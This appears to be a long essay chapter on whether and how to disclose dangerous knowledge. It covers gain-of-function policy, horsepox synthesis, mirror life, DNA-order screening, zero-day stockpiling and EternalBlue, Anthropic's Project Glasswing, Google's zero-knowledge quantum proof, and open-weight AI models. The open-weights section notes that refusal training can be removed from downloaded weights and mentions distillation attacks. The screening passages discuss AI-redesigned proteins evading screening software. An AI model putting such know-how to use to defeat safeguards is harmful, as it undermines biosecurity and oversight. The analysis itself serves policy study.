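The board concluded that dangerous research should be dealt with before anyone did it. American rules since then have mostly worked through funding. Epstein traces them from a 2013 framework for H5N1, which required officials above the funding agency to review certain proposals. Epstein considers its most important condition to be that the virus could arise naturally, because a pathogen that would never arise naturally threatens people only if the research goes wrong.

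In 2014 federal laboratories reported a series of accidents. One laboratory had shipped live anthrax that was supposed to be dead, and another had contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of the accidents involved engineered viruses, but a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was essential and that nobody could accurately assess its benefits in advance. That October the government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The health department ended its pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review.

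The department reviewed only four projects under the new rules in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of the third and rejected the fourth. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research of this kind. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the work was not being reviewed.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for some research on the grounds that it should not happen in any circumstances, in the United States or abroad. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy replaces earlier systems based on a list of pathogens with one based on the possible consequences of the research. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control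 Today, 2026) reports objections from infectious disease specialists, who fear that the ban will leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks.

A funding rule prevents dangerous knowledge from being produced, which is better than trying to contain it later, but it applies only to people who want the funding. Epstein points out that covering private research would require new regulations or a new law. The American government also cannot stop a foreign laboratory that funds its own work.

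### Horsepox and the most willing author

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had recreated the horsepox virus using DNA that a company had made to order. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. The team wanted to develop a better smallpox vaccine. Evans also thought the work would end an argument about whether a virus like this could be made from ordered DNA. Critics replied that other smallpox vaccines already existed, and that the paper would be most useful to someone who wanted to recreate smallpox.

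The experiment went ahead without a vote like the one held over H5N1. One team and its backers judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and everyone else had to accept the consequences. This is a simple case of the unilateralist's curse. The same problem affects publication. If ten journals each had an independent 20% chance of accepting a risky paper, an author willing to try them all would have an 89% chance of publishing it. In 1940 Gregory Breit could keep fission papers out of print by persuading a few editors, but nobody could do that now because an author can post a manuscript online in an afternoon.

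The harm from the paper is easy to exaggerate, because scientists had built the much smaller polio virus from DNA in 2002 and specialists expected larger viruses to follow. But it did weaken an old safeguard. Officially, only two laboratories in the world hold live smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. If a skilled team can recreate a close relative from purchased DNA, guarding those two stocks is no longer enough, and much more depends on the companies that sell DNA.

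### How far a written method gets a beginner

In Hong and colleagues' trial of 153 novices, 6.6% of those using only the internet completed the core tasks, as did 5.2% of those who also had AI. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed much higher rates, about 19% without AI and about 40% with it. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it.

The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that laboratory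 skill is easier to pick up by watching than by reading.

Tacit knowledge mattered more for some skills than for others. For example, 55% of beginners in the internet group and 69% in the AI group mastered a basic skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor.

The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did each task separately, so completing the core tasks did not show that they could run a whole project. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over its design.

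This suggests that most people who could read the H5N1 papers could not have repeated the work, but trained virologists were always the most able to use the missing details.

### A warning before anyone could do it

The proteins and DNA of living things have a handedness, like a left or right glove. Mirror life would be made entirely from the opposite versions. Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 co-authors warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024) that mirror bacteria could evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create such organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, estimated that the ability to create mirror life was 10 to 30 years away and noted that some of the group had spent years working towards it.

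The board saw the H5N1 work only after both teams had finished. In this case there was not yet a method to withhold, and no one was in the lead, so no one had to fear being a few months behind a rival. The people calling for restraint included those most likely to have succeeded first, and they gave up a distant goal rather than a finished paper or product. Szilard had much less room for restraint in 1939, when several laboratories were within weeks of measuring the same number.

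Publishing a warning about a danger can also alert people who might want to create it. The size of that risk depends on what else they would need. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate it would cost $500 million to $1 billion to make mirror life, starting from current knowledge. Almost no terrorist group could afford that. A state could, but a bacterium that might spread everywhere and harm the country that released it would make a poor weapon.

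As an invented example, suppose that without a warning, well-meaning scientists have a 10% chance of creating mirror bacteria within 30 years and malicious ones 0.5%. If a warning halves the first figure and doubles the second, the total chance falls from about 10% to 6%. With the first figure halved, the total would rise only if the warning increased the chance of malicious creation more than elevenfold. This example illustrates why publicity makes more sense when most of the danger comes from people who would stop if they understood it. The balance may change as the work gets cheaper, because malicious people will still be able to read the warning.

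Secrecy would have been a poor alternative because funders and biologists in many countries were working on the ingredients for ordinary reasons, and none could avoid a danger they had not heard of. *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that the threat is avoidable "only if we have common knowledge of it". Privately warning a few laboratories would also have left each unsure whether the others had agreed to stop.

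Since then, the debate has largely been about which research to restrict. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* describes plans for meetings in 2025, hosted by the National University of Singapore and others, to scrutinise the findings and discuss how to prevent the risks. After a workshop on the subject, Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) called for *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"*. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The main objection came from scientists who make mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and could become useful medicines. Ting Zhu, a leading researcher in that field, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against restricting such work because of an organism that nobody was close to making.

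The December 2024 warning did not oppose making mirror molecules, but they are also steps towards a mirror cell, so a ban on making the cell still allows much of the work that leads to it. The commitments so far are promises and recommendations, and no inspectors check whether they are kept. They are untested because nobody can break them yet. If a company came within a year of making a mirror cell and saw a profitable use for it, the promises would be much harder to keep.

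### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer is ordering and who the customer is, and these checks can still help prevent misuse after dangerous research is published. In 2010 competing companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on screening practices, and it now has more than 40 members in ten countries. But in June 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* described most screening as still voluntary and uneven. Careful screening raises a company's costs, so voluntary rules give the least careful suppliers a competitive advantage.

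On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy that carries penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life sciences money will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, who must check customers and screen all but very short orders with software that a government institute has verified. The same applies to machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Researchers who violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027. Privately funded buyers are exempt, but bills before Congress would cover the whole market.

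Specialists welcomed the policy but saw gaps in it. In 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the institute has enough money for the job. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objects to the exemption for short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules apply only to new machines and only in the United States, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about other countries because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American rules. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

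Screening does not have to be perfect if suppliers report the dangerous orders they catch. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds this work. More than 80% of suppliers should be screening, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to those that screen, about 72% of suppliers would stop a dangerous order. An attacker who picks suppliers at random and can keep trying after a refusal has an 81% chance of success within five attempts. If the first refusal leads quickly to an arrest, the chance is 28%. An attacker who knew which suppliers were careless would succeed at once, which is why Sentinel also wants to keep that information from outsiders.

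Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that screening may become less useful. Because of technical advances, screening only longer orders is already insufficient, and AI agents may get past many current systems. The researchers say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

### Sharing sensitive data in tiers

In October 2023 Microsoft researchers found that freely available AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed them. They first told a small group of suppliers and officials, as security researchers do with software flaws. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Bruce Wittmann recalls that the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two. The team then tested many more proteins, and in July 2024 it told the whole consortium about the flaw and the improved software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against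 generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years, much longer than fixing the problem. Some advisers wanted everything published so that people could build better defences, while other advisers wanted nothing published. When the team submitted a paper without the most sensitive material, the journal's reviewers asked for some of that material.

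The solution was close to what the flu board had lacked in 2012. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers sorted their data and code into tiers by how much harm they could do. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the material and considers requests for access. Applicants say who they are and why they want it, an expert committee decides, and those it approves sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The arrangement allows material to be released once the danger has passed and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. *Science* accepted the arrangement, which Microsoft believes is a first for a leading journal.

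Tessa Alexanian, who worked on the system at IBBIS before joining Sentinel Bio, says the team judged each piece of data by whether publishing it would make an attacker's task easier than it already was. That test allowed the team to publish much more than it had in its first draft. A capable person could repeat much of the work with AI tools that were already public, so the tiers mostly slow an attacker down. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply, which partly addresses the worry about excluding unknown scientists.

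The flu papers would have been a harder case for such a system. Suppliers had repaired their software before Wittmann and colleagues published, and no country needed the withheld files to protect its population. In 2012 no comparable fix existed for a pandemic flu virus, and some of the people requesting the details ran the laboratories that would have had to detect it.

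## Software flaws kept secret and made public

Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider take control of the computer that runs it. Someone who finds such a flaw can keep it secret, use it, sell it or report it to the people who maintain the program. Thousands of people make this choice every year, and many flaws eventually become public. Researchers can therefore measure how attackers use a flaw while few people know about it and after it becomes public.

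A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers use before the maintainers know about it, so the maintainers have had zero days to repair it. An *exploit* is a tool that takes advantage of a flaw, and a *patch* is a program change that removes the flaw.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras compared attacks before and after disclosure, using records from 11 million computers that shared data with the security company Symantec. For flaws that had since become public, they searched for malicious files that had appeared before the announcement. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that had not previously been identified as zero-days. The attacks had begun between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, according to eWeek, and 312 days before on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much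 as 100,000 times.

Most of the early attacks reached very few of the 11 million computers. An attacker who knows of a secret flaw has reason to save it for valuable targets because each use may reveal it, as with Window. Once the flaw is public, the attacker has no secret to protect and does best to attack quickly, before people install the patch.

The number of attacks is a poor measure of harm. One theft from a defence ministry may do more damage than thousands of attempts on home computers, many of which antivirus software blocks. The method also misses flaws that nobody has disclosed yet.

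### How long a secret lasts

A government that keeps a flaw secret risks someone else finding it. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) measured that risk using a private collection of more than 200 flaws and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) gives their average life as 6.9 years and the median time to build a working exploit as 22 days. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* adds that a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.5 years and a quarter lasted more than 9.5, and that no feature of a flaw predicted whether its life would be short or long. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection.

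Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher figure using public records of flaws in widely used software. In their revised paper, 12.7% of the flaws had more than one discoverer. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system, and for both, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

The two studies drew their flaws from different sources. RAND's came from professional exploit developers, who may look where others do not. Those in the public records came largely from researchers searching the same popular programs, often for the same rewards, so two of them are more likely to find the same flaw. Neither study could examine a government's own stock of secret flaws. An earlier version of Herr and colleagues' paper suggested that flaws the US government kept secret and others rediscovered might account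 for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, but that figure depended on an estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency held.

The difference matters more the longer a government keeps a flaw secret. At 5.7% a year, someone else has a 25% chance of finding the flaw within five years. If 12.7% were also a yearly rate, the chance would be 49%.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a secret US National Security Agency exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that some staff had wondered whether the flaw was too dangerous to hide. The secret got out through theft, which neither study of rediscovery measures. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's tools. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft once it understood what the group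 had.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry attack begins | 59 |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack begins | 105 |

Publication gave two hostile states a working tool, which was used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. The attackers behind WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. NotPetya began in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world, and the White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

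The private warning gave users of supported Windows versions a month to install the patch before the exploit became public, and almost two months before WannaCry. Patched computers were protected against the method WannaCry used to spread. Without the warning, Microsoft would have started work on the patch only after the exploit was public.

Britain's National Audit Office, which examines government spending, investigated why the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of English hospital trusts. The health service's digital agency had sent alerts in March and April, but every infected organisation was running Windows without the patch or in a version that Microsoft no longer supported. Hospitals cannot easily switch off equipment to update it, and manufacturers control the software in some scanners. Microsoft made a patch for the old Windows XP freely available only after the attack had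 started, but most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available since March.

Microsoft had rated the March patch as critical but had not announced that thieves had a working exploit. To a hospital's computer staff, it was one urgent update among many. A more explicit warning might have persuaded more of them to install it quickly, but it would also have directed attackers to the flaw.

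NotPetya struck more than six weeks after WannaCry had made front pages around the world, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain why it still had victims. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network. If each of 300 computers in an office is 99% likely to have the patch, there is a 95% chance that at least one does not.

### Using, keeping or disclosing

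Suppose, using invented values, that keeping a flaw for a year is worth 1 to an intelligence agency, and that its country loses 10 if a rival obtains and uses it. Keeping the flaw is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is below 10%. The agency would therefore keep it at RAND's rate of 5.7%, but disclose it at the 12.7% of Herr and colleagues, if that is read as a yearly rate. Theft adds to either figure. A separate 5% yearly risk of theft would raise RAND's rate to about 10.4%, just enough to reverse the decision. A thief may also take the agency's whole collection at once.

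Technology Decisions reports an argument against disclosure. If a government discloses a flaw that its rival doesn't know about, the rival can repair its own computers and still keep secret any flaws it has found. Two governments that reason this way can both go on stockpiling flaws. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia studied this problem in *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (2010), where each country chooses between saving flaws for attack and getting them repaired. Saving a flaw can be the better choice for a country even when repairing it would make everyone safer, including the country's own citizens.

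A government that keeps a flaw must also decide when to use it. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014), describe a flaw by two probabilities. *Persistence* is the chance that it will still work next month if the holder leaves it alone. *Stealth* is the chance that it will still work next month if the holder uses it now. Using the flaw therefore reduces its chance of surviving the month by persistence minus stealth. The holder should attack when the present stakes exceed that reduction multiplied by the value of still having the flaw next month.

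The figures in the table are illustrative. The stakes each month are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and the attacker gains that amount by attacking.

| Persistence | Stealth | Lowest stakes worth an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 6 |
| 90% | 50% | 4 |
| 70% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 0% | 5 |

In the second row, holding the flaw next month is worth about 8.3. An attack reduces the chance of still having it by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of 3.3, so the attacker waits for stakes of at least 4. When persistence falls to 70%, the attacker has less reason to wait and will attack nearly any target.

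A public patch sharply lowers persistence for everyone who has the flaw, including holders who had been saving it for a crisis. This gives one reason for the rush that Bilge and Dumitras observed. A rumour that a patch is coming could also lower persistence before anyone can install the patch.

The model assumes a single holder with a fixed chance of losing the flaw. If several holders know about one another, each has a further reason to attack early, because another's attack could expose the flaw. If none knows about the others, all may wait too long.

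### Telling the repairers first

*Coordinated disclosure* means telling those who can repair a weakness before telling everyone else. Software companies often ignored private reports, so in the 1990s frustrated finders started publishing flaws on open mailing lists to force the companies to act. Others thought that publishing any flaw just helped attackers. Coordinated disclosure emerged as a compromise and became an international standard. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), which deals with a much larger flaw, traces this history.

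Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the usual timetable:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, who prepare a patch.
2. The maintainers release the patch and users start to install it.
3. The finder publishes the details about 45 days after the patch, or 90 days after discovery if there is still no patch.

The deadline gives maintainers a reason to act, since the flaw will become public whether or not they have repaired it. Staging the release also partly addresses the unilateralist's curse, because finders who follow the same custom do not each have to judge when publication is safe. The custom cannot stop a criminal who has found the same flaw from ignoring it.

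Attackers first get useful information at the second stage, when they can compare the old program with the new one and work out what changed. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's threat researchers see attackers using AI to get better at this. The researchers attribute the rise in attacks during 2026 to the quick use of a few high-risk flaws, many already patched, rather than to a surge in new zero-days.

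An old objection to reporting flaws is that it can create the danger it is supposed to prevent. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* asked whether searching for flaws was worth the effort, since so many remain and each announcement helps attackers. If 20% of users never install a patch and attackers always exploit a public flaw, disclosure exposes 20 users in 100. A flaw kept secret leaves every user exposed if attackers find it. If they find 5.7% of secret flaws each year, secrecy exposes an average of 5.7 users in 100 during the first year and 25 over five years, so it is safer than disclosure at first but more dangerous later. At a yearly rate of 12.7%, it becomes more dangerous in the second year.

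The assumption about attackers is pessimistic, because they ignore most public flaws. Whether keeping a flaw secret is ever safer than publishing it depends on how soon someone else will find it, and AI has greatly shortened that time.

### A hundred thousand flaws

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year. Another count the next morning gave 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Before June, Microsoft's monthly releases usually repaired about 100 flaws, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. The October release repaired 1,415, only one of which attackers were known to have used beforehand.

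VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the year's flaws, roughly the same share as before. Because the total had doubled, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, reaching 1,363 by mid-November. Other lists differ. Cisco Talos found that published flaws rose by 105% over a year while additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%, so the share fell by about a third. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025.

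Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks these numbers, deliberately does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of published ones. More organisations can now add flaws to the public register, so its total grows partly for administrative reasons, unlike the lists of exploited flaws. Attackers may also exploit some recent flaws later. The counts are good evidence that the number of exploited flaws is rising and that most published flaws never lead to a known attack, but weak evidence that the proportion exploited is stable.

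Defenders have less time to react than they used to. VulnCheck found that the median delay between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. When a demonstration of an exploit had been made public, 88% of the attacks seen by the security company CrowdStrike began within 48 hours of its release. In June the American cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days and then check whether an intruder had already got in. A hospital that takes two months to repair a flaw, as many did in 2017, far exceeds that limit.

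### Project Glasswing and the backlog

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders search their software before attackers had a comparable model. It extended coordinated disclosure from individual flaws to a tool for finding them.

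Within about six weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also used the model to search over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, and found 23,019 possible flaws. People normally checked each finding before Anthropic reported it, but the company also sent 1,129 unchecked findings to maintainers who asked for them. According to company figures quoted in Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. Anthropic acknowledged that repair was now the bottleneck and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

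VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by 2 November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. The backlog had grown since the previous count eight weeks earlier, as the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a further 4,866 flaws had reached maintainers without a recorded fix.

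These figures understate what the project repaired. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. The ledger seems incomplete even for open-source software. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's summary page gave 421 repairs, while the ledger listed 202. But even with twice as many fixes, thousands of reported flaws would remain unrepaired.

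The findings also vary in quality. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic later offered projects a service that sent reports with less checking. Of the first 34 published reports from this service to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers confirmed six, all minor, and rejected 19, each of which still took up a volunteer's time.

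### When a head start runs out

A head start is useful only if maintainers repair the flaw before the head start ends. Suppose finders report ten flaws a day to a group of maintainers who can repair five, in the order received. A flaw reported on day 10 waits 10 days, one reported on day 60 waits 60, and every flaw reported after day 90 reaches its 90-day deadline without a patch. Better tools for finding flaws only lengthen the queue. If one report in ten is serious and the maintainers can tell which, they can repair all the serious flaws right away and let the rest wait. But sorting also takes time, and a model that rates nearly everything as serious is little help.

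Owners who could pay staff to repair their code used their head start well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Businesses using a weaker public model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Early access probably worked as Anthropic intended for these owners. Volunteers had the same warning but fewer people to make repairs, and many users of their software will be slow to install the fixes.

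A backlog also makes secrecy less reliable. Between September and November, findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to about 1,670, and maintainers had patched at least 18 flaws before the company reported them. VulnCheck attributes the duplicates to other people finding the same flaws while reports waited. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, so the figure may overstate rediscovery. But when many searchers use similar models on the same code, they are likely to find the same flaws, so RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year is probably much too low for such software.

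Anthropic may never have been the sole holder. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *Taking Stock*, disputes that Anthropic's model was better than others at finding flaws, and he complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders cannot check the company's data. If other models could find most of the same flaws in April, the head start was shorter, and withholding one model protected less, than it seemed.

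In October the curl project stopped keeping reports of minor and moderate flaws private and began discussing them in public from the start. Only serious flaws are still kept private, and over 90% of recent reports had fallen below that level. Public discussion lets more people help with the repair, though attackers can read it too. That tradeoff is sensible when a flaw is minor and the project is short of people to fix it. For a serious flaw, it would show attackers how to exploit the flaw before a fix was written.

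In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic planned to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them and getting the patches installed. If repair remains the bottleneck, this should do more good than finding many more flaws.

### Proving a secret without revealing it

In March 2026 researchers at Google tried to announce a dangerous method without releasing it. Bitcoin and many other systems rely on elliptic curve cryptography, which an ordinary computer cannot break in any practical time. A large enough quantum computer could, though nobody has built one. The researchers had designed an attack that would need fewer than 500,000 physical *qubits* (the basic units of such a machine), about a twentieth of earlier estimates. Once prepared, the machine could break a key in roughly nine minutes.

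Babbush and colleagues thought defenders needed to know the resources an attack would require, because anyone who relied on the old estimates might put off replacing their cryptography. But they did not want to give attackers the design, and they feared that an unsupported claim would look like an attempt to frighten cryptocurrency owners. So they used a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical way to convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it.

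The team wrote a public program that takes a secret design, checks its size, and tests whether it correctly performs the most computationally demanding step of the attack on 9,000 inputs. The program derives those inputs from a digital fingerprint of the design, so the team cannot choose easy cases. The proof shows that the program ran on a design that passed, revealing that the attack exists and what computing resources it needs while keeping the method hidden.

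A zero-knowledge proof is close to what Nazi Germany lacked with its nerve agents, a way to make an enemy believe in a weapon without explaining it. It works only for secrets that a computer can check, and it can go wrong. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company used mistakes in Google's program to produce a valid-looking proof that it had a better attack than Google's, when it did not. Google repaired the program, and the mistakes did not affect its scientific result.

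The secret lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which gives designs that need similar computing resources to Google's. On the same day, Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, explained in his blog post *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the main idea was already in the team's earlier papers on another problem. Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, and now thinks researchers should simply publish.

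Gidney gives three reasons. Announcing a hidden solution draws far more people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, as the Livermore physicists said of the atomic bomb. And the proof identifies who has the secret, so someone might try to force it out of them. By September a group working in the open had produced designs that used fewer resources than Google's stated limits. However, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) caution in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* that differences in accounting prevent a strict comparison.

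The episode is a poor test of how much damage a failed secret can do, because the quantum computer needed to use the design did not exist in 2026. It is a better test of timing, because two months of secrecy covered very little of the time needed for repairs. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) gives 2029 as Google's own target for moving to cryptography that quantum computers cannot break. Some repairs may never happen. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins sit in vulnerable accounts that have long been inactive, and nobody can move the coins to safety where the owner has died or lost the key.

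## AI models released for anyone to download

Using an AI model posted online requires only hardware that companies and universities in many countries already own, whereas Google's attack design was useless without a quantum computer that nobody had built.

Training a model sets its *weights*, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it responds. A developer who publishes the weights creates an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and alter. Publishing weights is closer to a pure general release than anything that happened with fission, nerve agents or germs, because everyone gets a working product on the same day.

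### What the download includes

Someone who downloads a model's weights can skip the training, which is usually the most expensive step, whereas someone who reads a bomb design still has to build the bomb. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending such releases, acknowledges that the weights are then "beyond the original developer's control".

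Anyone who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it. A model made of a trillion numbers, called weights, fills about a terabyte at one byte per weight, and it runs at a useful speed only if it fits entirely in the memory of a group of specialised chips. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity so quickly that it stopped taking new subscriptions after three days. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that this shortage made publishing the weights good business, because other companies could then run K3 on their own machines.

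Most developers also withhold details of how they trained their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A Swiss public consortium has shown that full openness is possible by releasing the weights, data and training code of a national model. But a rival who downloads a typical release gets today's model and still has to work out how to build the next one. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed more than most in January 2025, when it published the weights of its R1 model along with a paper on how it had trained the model.

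| | Kept inside the company | Sold as a monitored service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Staff | Customers the company accepts | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Who can spot misuse | The company | The company | Nobody in particular |
| Can the company withdraw it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can users get round the safeguards? | Only staff could | Sometimes, until the company responds | Yes, permanently |
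| What rivals get | Nothing, barring theft | Answers to learn from | The model itself |

A company that keeps a model to itself is a secret holder, and its rivals may not know the model exists. Selling access shows rivals what is possible, but the company can still switch the model off. It also lets rivals copy some of the model's capability through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic complained to the US Senate of "the largest known distillation attack", which it blamed on the Chinese company Alibaba. A well-funded rival may therefore learn a good deal from either a service or a download. The difference between the two matters much more to a criminal, who wants a model that nobody is monitoring.

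### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day each open model's weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on the same index.

| Open model | Developer's country | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
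| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap keeps growing until a better open model arrives. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Raschka's figures compare only released models, and companies with closed models may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

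Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average at about four months. Mozilla gets 4.4 months from data on the length of task that models can complete, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer delay for hacking skill, which is the more useful measure for judging danger. If that delay holds, an attack that only a closed model can carry out in April will be possible with a downloadable one by October or November.

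It is not clear that the gap between open models and the frontier is closing. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026), Dborin extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would disappear on that date. The title was partly a joke, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka put the gap at three months on a related index.

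### Hurrying leaders and helping laggards

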